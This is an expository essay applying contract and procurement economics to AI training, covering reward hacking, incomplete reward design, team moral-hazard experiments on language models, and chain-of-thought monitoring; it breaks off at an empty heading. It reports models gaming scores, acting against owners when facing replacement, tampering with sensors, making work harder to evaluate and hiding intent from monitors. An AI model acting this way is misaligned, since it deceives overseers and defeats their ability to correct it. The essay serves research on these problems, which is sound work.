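A fixed price is better than reimbursement if each unit of effort destroys less than 0.5 of quality. Above that level it is worse, even though some cost-cutting would still be worthwhile. In all of these cases, cost-cutting saves more than the lost quality is worth. The supplier does too much of it because it pays for the effort and keeps the saving, but bears none of the damage.

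If the buyer can verify the supplier's costs, it can share them with the supplier. A supplier that bore 20% of its costs would choose the efficient effort of 0.2. The buyer would need to know the figure of 0.8 to set that percentage, and if suppliers differed in efficiency, it would also have to account for rent.

Hart and colleagues rule out cost-sharing by assuming that costs, like quality, can't be proved to a court. They compare a private contractor, who controls the prison and can cut costs without permission, with a government employee, who needs permission. The employee and the government therefore bargain over the saving minus the damage and split it equally. With the figures above, the employee expects to keep 0.1 per unit of effort and chooses an effort of 0.1. The joint gain is 0.015, less than the efficient 0.02 but far better than the joint loss of 0.3 under the contractor.

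This assumes the employee is irreplaceable. If the government could carry out some of the employee's ideas with someone else in the job, it would have less reason to pay for them, and the employee would try even less.

The contractor can also look for ways to improve the service. It has to negotiate with the government for extra payment, but nobody can replace it and use its ideas. Hart and colleagues therefore find that costs are always lower with a contractor, but quality may be higher or lower. They contrast this with chapter 4 of Laffont and Tirole's 1993 book, where stronger incentives reduce both cost and quality.

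That chapter, as the Academy describes it, distinguishes goods by when consumers learn their quality. If consumers learn it only after buying, a supplier that cares mainly about current profits can cut quality without losing sales at first, so a buyer who values quality should reimburse more of the cost. If consumers can judge quality beforehand, poor quality reduces sales immediately. The buyer can reward the supplier for sales, which protects quality, and still give it strong incentives to cut costs.

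### Why more bidders may not help

A buyer who doesn't know a supplier's costs can ask several suppliers to bid. In the Laffont–Tirole model, competition reduces the buyer's uncertainty about costs, so the buyer can offer stronger incentives while paying less rent. In the first example, two low-cost suppliers would bid the fixed price down from 2.9 to 2.5. But the buyer learns only the price from a bid, and the lowest bidder may be charging less because its work is poor.

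*Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2026) credits Manelli and Vincent (1995) with the first analysis of this problem. In their model, each supplier's quality is fixed, and suppliers of better work have higher costs.

Suppose half of all suppliers do poor work, which costs them 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer. The other half do good work, which costs them 3 and is worth 7. The buyer can't tell them apart. It holds an auction in which the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid, which gives each supplier reason to bid its true cost. With two bidders, there are three possibilities.

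- Both do poor work (a probability of 1/4). The buyer pays 1 and gains 1.
- One does each kind (1/2). The poor supplier wins, the buyer pays 3 for work worth 2, and it loses 1.
- Both do good work (1/4). The buyer pays 3 and gains 4.

The buyer gains 0.75 on average, but would have gained 1.5 by offering 3 to a supplier chosen at random. Adding bidders doesn't close this gap, because the average gain never rises above 1 however many suppliers bid. With five bidders, the auction selects poor work 31 times in 32, and the average gain is only 0.78.

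Manelli and Vincent showed that a buyer in this position may do best to make take-it-or-leave-it offers to suppliers one after another. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023) proposed keeping the auction but setting a floor price. Suppliers who would have bid less all bid the floor, and the buyer chooses among them by lottery. In the example, a floor of 3 produces the same result as the random offer.

Zhang generalises the floor. Let $q$ be a supplier's quality and also its cost, and let $v(q)$ be the value of its work. What the buyer expects to gain from such a supplier is

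$$v(q) - q - \frac{F(q)}{f(q)},$$

which is the value minus the cost and minus the rent, with $F$ and $f$ playing the same part as in the effort formula. Over a range of suppliers where this expression falls as $q$ rises, the cheaper ones are the better bargain, and the buyer wants them to compete on price. Where it rises, price competition selects the wrong ones. Zhang's best auction therefore allows bids only within certain intervals. A supplier whose preferred bid lies in a gap rounds it up to the next permitted amount, where it ties with others and has the same chance of winning as they do. Under some conditions, the only restriction needed is a floor.

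A supplier may also decide how well to work only after it has won the contract. In *Competitive Procurement With Ex Post Moral Hazard*, Chakraborty, Khalil and Lawarree (2021) study bidders who differ in how burdensome they find effort. The buyer cannot see the winner's effort and pays according to whether the project succeeds, and the supplier has limited liability. A supplier that finds effort very burdensome may bid as though it didn't, win the contract and then slack, hoping that the project succeeds anyway.

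To prevent this, the buyer has to make honest bidding worthwhile for high-cost suppliers, and that gets harder as the number of bidders grows. Suppose half of all suppliers have low effort costs and the contract always goes to one of them if any bid. With two bidders, a high-cost supplier wins with probability 0.25 if it is honest and 0.75 if it pretends to have low costs. With five bidders, the probabilities are about 0.01 and 0.39, so pretending makes it 31 times as likely to win.

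If a high-cost supplier that posed as low-cost, won and then slacked would earn 0.1, an honest high-cost winner must earn at least 0.3 with two bidders and 3.1 with five. High-cost suppliers win less often with five bidders, but the rent the buyer expects to pay them still rises from 0.075 to about 0.097. Competition still has its usual benefit of reducing low-cost suppliers' rent, so the buyer is worse off with more bidders only if the temptation to slack is strong enough.

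When it is, Chakraborty and colleagues find that the buyer should limit the number of bidders. If the buyer can't do that, it should sometimes award the contract to a less efficient supplier over a more efficient one, which gives high-cost suppliers a better chance of winning honestly. An earlier draft, *Competitive Procurement with Ex Post Moral Hazard* (Chakraborty, Khalil and Lawarree, 2019), adds that some competition always helps when the buyer can ask different types of supplier for different amounts of effort.

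Auction models from the 1980s, including one by Laffont and Tirole, found no such harm. In those models the buyer could either observe quality directly or work out the supplier's effort from its actual cost, once the bid had revealed how efficient the supplier was. Suppliers could also bear losses, so a bidder who exaggerated its efficiency would only have committed itself to a contract it couldn't fulfil profitably.

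### What happened under different contracts and auctions

Evidence on contract form comes mainly from regulated industries. The Academy cites two studies of American telephone companies. Companies under a price cap, which works like a fixed price, charged lower rates on average and reported higher profits than companies whose prices followed their costs. This matches the Laffont–Tirole model's prediction that customers gain from lower costs while efficient firms collect rents. But efficient firms also have more reason to seek a price cap, so some of the difference may predate the contracts. Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002) estimated a model of French public transport that allows for the firms' hidden costs and effort. They concluded that cost reimbursement reduced welfare because operators made too little effort to save money, and that giving operators a choice between a fixed price and reimbursement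 would have raised welfare considerably.

Neither set of results shows what happened to the quality that a contract couldn't specify. Chakraborty and colleagues point to evidence on this from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Puckrein and colleagues (2016) found that distribution of diabetes supplies got worse after Medicare began a trial of competitive bidding.

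Eun (2019) studied a South Korean procurement rule that sets a random cutoff and rejects bids below it. Chakraborty and colleagues report his estimate that the rule lowers social cost by 7% compared with a standard auction won by the lowest bidder. Theories of careless low bidders would predict such a gain. However, his estimate comes from a counterfactual analysis, so it depends on his model of how firms would have bid under the other rule, not on a comparison of finished projects.

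Buyers sometimes pass over the lowest bid even when their rules favour it. Bajari and colleagues (2014) found that nearly 4% of contracts in auctions run by California's transport department went to someone other than the lowest bidder. That figure alone doesn't show whether the department was worried about quality.

### When only the supplier knows the cheaper route

In the prison example, the buyer knew that each unit of saving would destroy 0.8 of quality. But often the supplier knows of a method the buyer hasn't thought of, and only the supplier can judge how it affects the result. The buyer can't price the damage into the contract or forbid a method it can't name. It can insist on a familiar method, but then it loses any saving that wouldn't have harmed quality.

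Suppose a supplier on a fixed price can search for a cheaper method that would save it 1. Half of these methods lower quality by 0.2 and half by 1.2. The supplier keeps the whole saving, so it uses whichever method it finds, and the joint gain averages 0.3 before the cost of searching. If the supplier had to show the buyer the method and ask permission, the buyer would reject the ones that lower quality by 1.2, and the average would rise to 0.4.

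But requiring permission weakens the supplier's reason to search. If the two sides split the net gain equally, as in Hart and colleagues' model, the supplier expects only 0.2 from a search that would have brought it 1 under a fixed price. When searching costs 0.1, the supplier searches either way, and requiring permission raises the joint gain by 0.1. When searching costs 0.25, a supplier that needs permission doesn't search, but one that is free to choose still does, for a joint gain of 0.05. Requiring permission also depends on the buyer noticing when a supplier has changed its method without asking.

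Giving the supplier discretion thus helps the buyer most when good methods are hard to find and rarely damage anything the buyer can't measure. Hart and colleagues find that a contractor is clearly better than an employee when cutting costs does little harm to quality. They find the same when there is little cost to cut and employees have weak incentives, because the contractor's main advantage is then a stronger motive to improve the service. Employees do better when the lost quality cancels out nearly all of the savings, provided that improvements don't matter much or that employees have almost as much reason as contractors to look for them.

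The result changes when consumers can judge quality and switch between competing suppliers. A supplier that cuts corners then has to accept a lower price, so it has its own reason to weigh the damage against the saving. In the extreme case of perfect competition at every level of quality, Hart and colleagues find that private supply reaches the first-best.

Even when a cheaper method does no harm, the buyer benefits only if the price falls. Under a fixed price, the supplier keeps the saving until renewal, when a buyer who has seen the lower cost will offer less. A supplier that expects this has reason to keep its costs up or not to invest in the cheaper method at all. Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied this problem by extending their model to repeated contracts. According to the Academy, a buyer that could commit in advance would do best to offer the same menu in both periods and ignore what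 it had learned in the first.

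## Does an AI model have effort to hide?

The economic models described so far assume a supplier that uses its own resources to do the work. A careless bricklayer, for example, saves time and energy. An AI model that answers carelessly doesn't obviously save anything, because someone else pays for the chips and electricity. A company that sells access to models does pay for them, so it has a financial reason to use less computing. The comparison with a hired supplier therefore fits such a company more directly than it fits a model in training.

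### What a developer can see

A developer can record far more about a model than an employer can about a worker. It can save every token and every intermediate calculation, ask the model the same question a thousand times, and read all of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

A developer can have a complete record of a model's computation and still not know how the model reached its answer. A model that correctly answers a question about a contract dispute may have worked through the clauses, reproduced a similar case from its training data, or picked up a hint in the wording of the question. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, note that anyone with access can read a model's weights, but that the algorithms those weights carry out are hard to reverse-engineer. They add that a model's explanation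 of a decision usually comes after the fact.

How the model reached its answer is therefore hidden in practice, even though it is recorded. A developer can base a reward on the number of tokens because it can count them, but it can't base one on whether the model reasoned soundly until someone finds a way to measure that from the record.

### What takes the place of cost?

The most direct substitute for cost is a penalty on length or computation. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the developer subtracts $\lambda$ for every thousand tokens. Working through a problem takes 2,000 tokens and succeeds with probability 0.8. A quick answer takes 500 tokens and succeeds with probability 0.6. The longer route scores at least as well on average when

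$$0.8 - 2\lambda \geq 0.6 - 0.5\lambda, \quad \text{that is, when } \lambda \leq 0.13.$$

A penalty of 0.2 would push the model towards quick answers, but the developer chose this penalty and can see the model incur it. If a thousand tokens cost the developer the equivalent of 0.05, it can set the penalty at 0.05 and get the balance it wants between accuracy and expense. However, it can't see whether the 2,000 tokens were useful. The model may settle on an answer early and fill the remaining space with text that looks like checking.

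A fixed token budget forces a trade-off between tasks even when there is no penalty for using tokens. If a model has 2,000 tokens to write and test a program, each token it uses on one task is unavailable for the other. This matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's case in which all tasks draw on the same attention, and rewarding only the program can lead the model to use no tokens on testing.

Some routes are also harder to find than others. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a shortcut turns up in one attempt in 100 and the intended solution in one in 10,000, and both earn full reward. In the first 1,000 attempts, the model will almost certainly find the shortcut, which training then strengthens, but it has only about a 10% chance of finding the intended solution.

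As in Hermalin and Katz's result, doubling the reward wouldn't help, since both routes earn it. Their supplier compares the costs of the two routes, but no such comparison happens here. The remedy can also differ, because a developer can show the model examples of the intended solution until it produces that solution often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

### How a model differs from a hired supplier

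In the first worked example, the buyer settled for low effort because a large enough bonus cost too much. In training, the reward is only a number, so raising it from 2.5 to 5 costs the developer nothing. The developer can also subtract points, so limited liability doesn't apply. The model has no outside offer, so there is no participation condition to meet. The developer therefore saves no rent by accepting worse work.

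Risk also matters less. Holmstrom's repairman needed some protection from bad luck, which gave his employer a reason to weaken the incentive. Under a training method that maximises average reward, a guaranteed reward of 0.5 is as good as an even chance of 0 or 1, unless the developer deliberately trains the model to avoid risk. Noisy rewards slow learning, but they don't give the developer the employer's reason to weaken the incentive.

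Imperfect measures remain a problem even without rent or risk. If a developer rewards code for passing tests but can't measure its security, the model may learn to neglect security. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The problem may be worse for models than for employees, because an employer has to pay for strong incentives and so has a reason to limit them.

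A developer can also try to train a model to be careful even where no reward depends on it, whereas an employer mostly has to look for people who already care about their work. In the two-task example, a supplier with a stronger private motive kept doing some unmeasured work at a pay rate that led a supplier with a weaker motive to do none. But the developer has to judge from the model's behaviour whether training instilled such a motive or only the appearance of one.

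The economic argument applies even if a model doesn't want anything or weigh up rewards, because training favours whatever behaviour scores well. Its predictions are weaker in that case, though. A person who understands a bonus scheme can exploit it on the first day, whereas training may stop before it reaches the highest-scoring behaviour.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A developer usually can't remove every conflict between its goals and an AI model's, even though it sets the model's rewards and shapes its preferences. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain why by comparing a reward function to a contract that doesn't cover every circumstance. For instance, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

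People who draft contracts can't foresee everything, find detail expensive, and leave out terms that a court couldn't verify. Reward designers also miss possibilities and economise on engineering, and nobody yet knows how to teach a machine certain goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward.

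They also consider the main weakness of the comparison. A worker arrives with their own interests, but an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so the system and the designer should in principle be on the same side. They reply that the system pursues the reward as written, so it is in conflict with the designer wherever that reward differs from what the designer meant. This is true even if the system is far too simple to resist being corrected.

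In the first worked example, selling the project to the supplier solved the problem. The equivalent for an AI system is giving it the designer's whole objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system for tagging photographs on a social network might also receive rewards based on the network's size, its advertising revenue and bad publicity. Unlike a web designer, the system needs no money to buy the project. But nobody can write down the whole objective, and a company's revenue depends on so much besides photo tags that it is a poor measure of any one tag.

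Human contracts have gaps too, and people usually fill them sensibly. Suppose a worker is paid for each box moved across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because breaking it could get them billed, fired or embarrassed. A robot trained with the same reward in an empty room would knock it over.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need to consult social norms in the same way. A fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough, because breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment. Language models have since made part of this easier because they can often describe such norms, but they may not follow them when the reward favours something else.

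### What the economic literature leaves out

Economists disagree with some AI safety researchers about how much harm such conflicts could do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned that AI systems could gradually gain influence at humanity's expense. The economist Robin Hanson responded that research on buyers and suppliers gives little support to fears of catastrophe, because the rents in its models are usually modest. Christiano replied that his scenario requires only ordinary rents. An AI model earns no wage, but it might keep control of computing power or other resources, and the danger lies in what it does with them later. Economic models measure the rent but not how the supplier uses it.

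They are even less informative about unforeseen actions. Nearly all of them assume the buyer knows everything the supplier could do. Suppose a developer rewards a system for reducing a factory's recorded emissions, and the system can tamper with the sensors. An economist will predict tampering whenever it is easy enough, but only if the model already lists it among the system's possible actions.

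The literature also rarely covers suppliers who are more capable than the buyer, and most of it assumes that somebody can enforce the contract. Defenders of these economic models can answer that developers can still retrain their AI systems or switch them off, and that owners who lost this power would have a strong reason to stop using the systems. The economic models are therefore more useful for systems that people can still correct, but even then they don't provide a general estimate of the harm. Rents tend to be higher when work is harder to monitor, but developers can copy AI models cheaply, which could increase competition and push rents down.

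### Why can't an owner contract the problem away?

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks why an owner who knows that an AI system has a different objective can't write a contract that stops the system from pursuing it. In the basic model, Pinter rules out such a contract by assumption. The owner decides how much computing capacity to give the system, but takes its reward rule as given and can't enforce how it uses the capacity.

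The system divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. Its objective includes both the firm's expected profit and its score on the unauthorised task, so the cost of diverting capacity is lost profit.

In Pinter's numerical example, diverting the first bit of capacity reduces profit by 0.2 per unit. If the system's objective values the score at 0.15 per unit, the system diverts nothing, even though its objective differs from the owner's. If the value is 0.23, it diverts some capacity, and each further unit diverted adds less to the score than the one before.

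Market prices can limit the diversion. When AI systems throughout the economy divert more computation, firms need fewer workers, and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful computation more profitable, which gives each system a reason to return to useful work.

But Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out most business income and leave the scores untouched. When each unit of score is worth 0.23 and a disaster destroys 99% of output, the model has three possible outcomes, in which systems divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The chance of disaster is about 14% in the first and 99% in the last. A system that expects heavy diversion by other systems expects little profit to survive, so it diverts more.

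Pinter chose these figures to illustrate the mechanism. In a separate exercise, Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with relatively low diversion. These values are only the models' estimates, and Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory.

A developer could object that it does choose the reward rule. Pinter's assumption fits a firm that uses somebody else's model better than it fits the company that trained it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield address the developer's case, explaining that a developer writes the rule but can't write a complete one. Another weakness is that wages and prices influence the system only if it cares about the firm's profit. Pinter suggests that it might, because revenue pays for its computing budget.

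Pinter also lets owners pay for checks that make diversion less attractive. If every firm checks more, useful production rises, but wages also rise and partly offset the benefit. Shifting some spending from computing capacity to checks can still leave people better off.

### Hidden effort in teams

Developers also build systems in which several models work on one job, and another of Holmström's results applies to these. He showed in 1982 that when effort is hidden and team members divide everything they produce among themselves, there is generally no way of dividing it that leads all of them to make the efficient effort.

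Suppose two people produce $e_1 + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their efforts, and each person's effort has a cost of half its square. The surplus (output minus total cost) is largest when each exerts an effort of 1, which produces 2 at a total cost of 1 and leaves a surplus of 1. If they split the output equally, each gains only 0.5 from an extra unit of effort, so each stops at 0.5. They then produce 1 at a total cost of 0.25, and the surplus falls to 0.75. With ten people and equal shares, each stops at 0.1, and the surplus is 0.95 out of a possible 5.

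An outsider can solve the problem by taking all of the output unless it reaches 2, in which case the two members keep it. Each member then has reason to work fully, provided they expect the other to do so.

Rauba and colleagues argue that developers should analyse groups of models in these terms whenever the models have different information and conflicting goals. Models often have different information. A model that assigns tasks to others receives their answers but not everything they read or worked out. A developer could store all of that text, but checking it would take up much of the time that delegation was meant to save.

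Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that missing information does no harm if the models share a goal and report truthfully. Their evidence of conflict includes simulations in which models faced replacement and acted against their owners' interests. The researchers who ran these simulations created the conflict deliberately, so the results show that it can arise but not how often it does in ordinary use.

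### What happened when models faced a cost

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested 18 models in a game based on Holmström's team problem. Fourteen had publicly available weights, and four were frontier models available only as a service. In the basic game, two players each pick from a list of options. The value of each option is visible, but one option is secretly unsafe.

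Each player first chooses between answering an easy question, worth 0.35, and giving up 0.10 to find out which of the other player's options is unsafe. A player who finds out can post an anonymous warning. Both players then make their final choices. The best safe option earns a player 0.15, and each receives another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded as a team in every game, Claude Opus 4.8 in 77.8%, Muse Spark 1.1 in 22.2%, and Fable 5 in none. The best of the other 14 models succeeded in 27.3%, and 11 of them did worse than a program that made random valid moves, which succeeded in 11.7%. Many of these failures had nothing to do with saving effort. Some models gave answers in the wrong format, and Gemma-2-2B paid for the information 77.8% of the time, but this seldom led its partner to choose correctly.

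Raising the price of the information gives clearer evidence. Both players do better if they both pay than if neither does, as long as the price is below 0.30. But above 0.15, a player who expects the other to pay does better by answering the easy question. GPT-5.6 Sol paid every time when the information was free, 80% of the time at a price of 0.25, and 4.4% of the time at 0.40. The price strongly affected its choices, but it still usually cooperated at 0.25, where self-interest alone would have led it to answer the easy question.

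Malenfant then replaced the partner with a script that always cooperated and varied the tested model's share of the team's reward. The total reward was 1, so paying $k$ benefited the model only if its share was above $0.35 + k$. Paying was always better for the two players combined. Five models each made 3,015 decisions.

| Model | Paid when it lowered the model's own payoff | Paid when it raised the model's own payoff |
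|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 100% |

Every model correctly identified the higher payoff at least 99.7% of the time, so arithmetic errors don't explain the differences. Fable 5 often acknowledged that paying would cost it a little, but said it wouldn't sacrifice the other player's safety to save that amount. Its behavior resembles that of the worker who walks around the vase. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in only 14.8% of decisions where it stood to lose 0.05, but paid more often when it stood to lose more.

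Malenfant changed only the payoffs in the game, so the payoffs caused GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra to switch. But the payoffs were only numbers in the prompt. The prompt also made the model's private payoff its objective and required a short rationale covering payoff and either safety or format. The two models that switched most sharply may have just followed their instructions well. The experiment can't show whether a model would skip useful work to save real tokens.

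In another experiment, an automatic method called GEPA repeatedly rewrote the models' prompt and favoured versions that scored higher. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of players paying for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the original game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, and the new prompts told the model to choose the second-highest.

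When Malenfant removed that pattern, the model's success rate fell to 12.5% under the new prompts, compared with 89.1% under its original prompt. When he reversed the pattern, the rate fell to zero under the new prompts, compared with 100% under the original. GEPA also produced three prompts for Claude Opus 4.8 that all scored 100% in the original game, so a buyer who saw only those scores couldn't have told them apart. When the pattern changed, the prompt that had the model pay for the information every time kept working, but the two that relied on the shortcut failed.

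Malenfant prevented the shortcut by optimising the prompts on groups of games that looked identical but had different unsafe options. Muse Spark 1.1 then paid for the information every time and succeeded under all three patterns.

Malenfant also trained some models' weights, and the results fit the idea that a route can take effort because it is hard to find. SmolLM3-3B's success rate rose from 0.9% to 64.7% after it learned from examples of the full sequence of moves, but barely changed when training only rewarded correct actions. The comparison isn't clean because training on examples used a learning rate 200 times as high, so each step could change the model much more. Neither method used the game's payoffs as the reward, so the study doesn't show what happens to a model's weights when training itself penalizes helpful work.

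## What does rewarding final answers do to a model in training?

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they usually score its finished answer and not the steps that led to it. The score may come from a reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer, another AI system acting as a judge, or an automatic check, such as a test that a program has to pass. Even automatic checks, which look the hardest to fool, can reward bad reasoning. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a check which covers only the answer gives a correct guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation.

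Wang and Huang make the stronger claim that any AI model trained on an incomplete score will neglect whatever the score leaves out, whichever training method the developer uses. On their view, reward hacking is an equilibrium, not a bug that engineers can fix. They use the multitask model but replace the cost of effort with a fixed effort budget.

### How a partial score shifts effort

In the framework, an answer has $N$ qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, and the score covers only $K$ of them. The AI model has a budget of effort, $B$, which stands for computation. Effort $e_i$ on quality $i$ produces an amount $g_i(e_i)$, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The developer values a unit of quality $i$ at $w_i$, and the score pays $r_i$ for it if it covers that quality. Wang and Huang assume that the AI model divides its effort as if it were maximising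 $\sum \tilde{w}_i\, g_i(e_i)$, where

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{for a scored quality} \\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{for an unscored quality.} \end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the score drives the AI model's behaviour. The weight on what the developer actually wants, to the extent that the model has learned it, is $1-\lambda$.

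Suppose the developer values two qualities equally, at 1 per unit, but the score covers only the first. Effort of $e$ on either quality produces $\sqrt{e}$, the AI model has 100 units of effort, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The model does best when the last unit of effort on each quality adds the same weighted amount. With square roots, that means dividing effort in proportion to the squares of the weights. If the score gives 1 per unit of the first quality, the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the model puts 80 units of effort into the first quality and 20 into the second.

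| What the score pays per unit of quality 1 | Effort on quality 1 | Effort on quality 2 | Value to the developer | Loss against the first-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 | None |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 | 5% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 12.65 | 11% |

The score in the second row rewards the first quality exactly as much as the developer values it, so the distortion comes entirely from leaving out the second quality.

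The general proof works by contradiction. Every unscored quality keeps a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its true weight, and every scored quality keeps more. Suppose the AI model put more effort into some unscored quality than in the first-best. Diminishing returns mean the last unit of effort there would add little, so it would have to add equally little everywhere else. The other qualities have lost no more weight than this one, so they would all need at least as much effort as in the first-best, and the scored ones would need more. The total would exceed the budget, so effort on unscored qualities must fall below the first-best whenever every quality gets some effort.

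Wang and Huang justify the objective they assign to the AI model with Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that an economic model needs only to predict behaviour. On this view, the AI model only has to act as if it had that objective. They propose to test this by varying the token budget and the price of each task, and checking whether the AI model's choices are consistent with one another. Passing the test would show that some objective fits the behaviour, but not that it has the particular form they assume.

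The proposed method for estimating $\lambda$ is also doubtful. It would compare an AI model's behaviour under evaluation with its behaviour without evaluation. But a model that learned in training to pad its answers, because longer answers scored higher, may pad them just as much when nobody is scoring. The comparison would then give a $\lambda$ of zero even though scoring had thoroughly distorted the model's behaviour.

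### Predicting which qualities will suffer

Wang and Huang propose a distortion index, $D_i = \tilde{w}_i / w_i$, which a developer could compute before releasing a model. The index has its lowest possible value, $1-\lambda$, for every unscored quality. For scored qualities, the developer would ask experts how much each one matters and work out from the reward model how steeply the score rises with it.

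Wang and Huang use the index to explain flattery. Raters may struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake, so a reward model trained on their choices gives too much reward for pleasing the user and too little for accuracy. Excessive length has a similar explanation if longer answers tend to score higher. But both patterns were already well known, and they didn't compute the index for any actual reward model. Doing so would require varying a quality such as accuracy while holding the others fixed, which is hard for the qualities that developers have trouble measuring.

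The index also needs correcting. Wang and Huang state that an AI model puts too little effort into a scored quality whenever its index is below 1. In the two-quality example, a score that pays 0.8 gives the first quality an index of 0.9, yet the AI model spends 76 units on it, more than the first-best of 50. With a fixed budget, only the index of one quality relative to another matters. A higher index also doesn't always mean more effort. If the developer valued the second quality at 4 instead of 1, and the score paid 1 for the first, the first would have the higher index but get only 20 units, which is still more than the first-best of about 6.

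The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes a distortion index based on Wang and Huang's argument, but the index measures only how well tests cover each quality. The user lists the qualities that matter and labels each test with the ones it covers. A quality's index is 1 minus the ratio of its coverage to that of the best-covered quality, so honesty gets the maximum of 1 if no test covers it. The index can show a developer which qualities the tests miss, but not whether a model neglects them as a result, because the calculation uses neither the size of the reward nor the model's behaviour.

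### How general is the result?

The result depends on qualities competing for the same budget. If each quality in the example had its own budget of 50, the AI model would spend all 50 on each, however much the score rewarded it, and the developer would lose nothing. A coding system that has plenty of tokens left for a security check after finishing a program is closer to this case.

Effort on one quality may also improve another. Suppose a fifth of the effort on the first quality also counts towards the second. With a score that gives a reward of 1, the loss falls from 5.1% to 3.5%. If half counts, the loss disappears, because putting the whole budget into the first quality is then best for the developer too. Wang and Huang acknowledge that this overlap weakens the distortion, but they say the distortion persists unless the overlap is perfect, which this example contradicts.

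With no score, the AI model splits its fixed effort budget perfectly, as the first row of the earlier table shows, so a partial score can only do harm. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's version, paying for one task could help because it raised total effort. Wang and Huang's framework leaves out the main reason for training, which is to make a model better at the work.

They also argue that one overall score could not solve the problem because a single number covers only one dimension. But the developer's own valuation can be a single number too, and a score equal to the sum of both qualities would produce the 50–50 split. Baker's analysis of performance measures implies that a score should be judged by whether raising it also raises the value, which a single number can do well or badly.

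Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion keeps growing as AI systems gain tools, such as web browsers and databases. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all of them interact, 10 tools produce 55 qualities and 100 tools produce 5,050. A team that could build five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 qualities, but only 500 of the 5,050. Wang and Huang show that coverage tends to zero as tools are added unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

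The conclusion doesn't follow. It relies on distortion rising steadily as coverage falls. Wang and Huang cite their first result for this, but that result shows only that some distortion exists, not how its size changes with coverage. The next table extends the example to more qualities of equal worth, still with $\lambda = 0.5$ and a budget of 100.

| Number of qualities | Number scored | What the score pays for each | Loss against the first-best |
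|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | None |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 80% |

As the score covers a smaller share of the qualities, the loss first rises and then shrinks. When it covers one quality in a hundred, about 4 units of effort go into that quality, where 1 would be best, and the rest is spread evenly over the other 99. The last row shows how the distortion could become severe if a very strong reward were concentrated on a very narrow measure. More tools might lead to that, but we can't conclude so from the number of qualities alone.

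Counting qualities also treats them all as equally important. In the two-quality example, the score covers half the qualities and the loss is 5%. If the unscored quality were worth a tenth as much as the scored one, the score would still cover half of them, but the loss would be about 0.1%.

Wang and Huang report no experiments, but for future work they suggest giving the same AI model more tools and measuring whether it does worse on qualities that nobody scores. They also conjecture, though they acknowledge they haven't proved it, that a sufficiently capable model would start using some of its effort to make its work harder to evaluate, and that greater capability could then leave the developer worse off.

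### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Developers can also reward the visible steps, which is called process reward. Flawed steps suggest flawed reasoning even when the answer is right, so process reward adds the kind of signal that Holmstrom's informativeness principle favours.

In an early experiment, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared rewarding only final answers with supervising the reasoning steps, using school-level math word problems. Both methods produced about the same number of correct answers, and rewarding final answers required fewer human labels. But getting the steps right as well required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that had learned to imitate such feedback. The team's best system cut the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier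 work.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained two reward models to pick the best of many attempted solutions to harder problems. The one trained on people's judgements of individual steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, and the one trained on final answers did so 72.4% of the time. Because the reward models only chose among finished solutions, the experiment didn't show what happens when a model is trained for a long time to produce steps that a grader rates highly.

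Recent reasoning models write long working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, training shapes these notes only indirectly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the notes may therefore contain things the model is rewarded for leaving out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. A developer can have a second AI system, called a monitor, read the notes for signs of misbehavior.

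### Why grading the reasoning can spoil it

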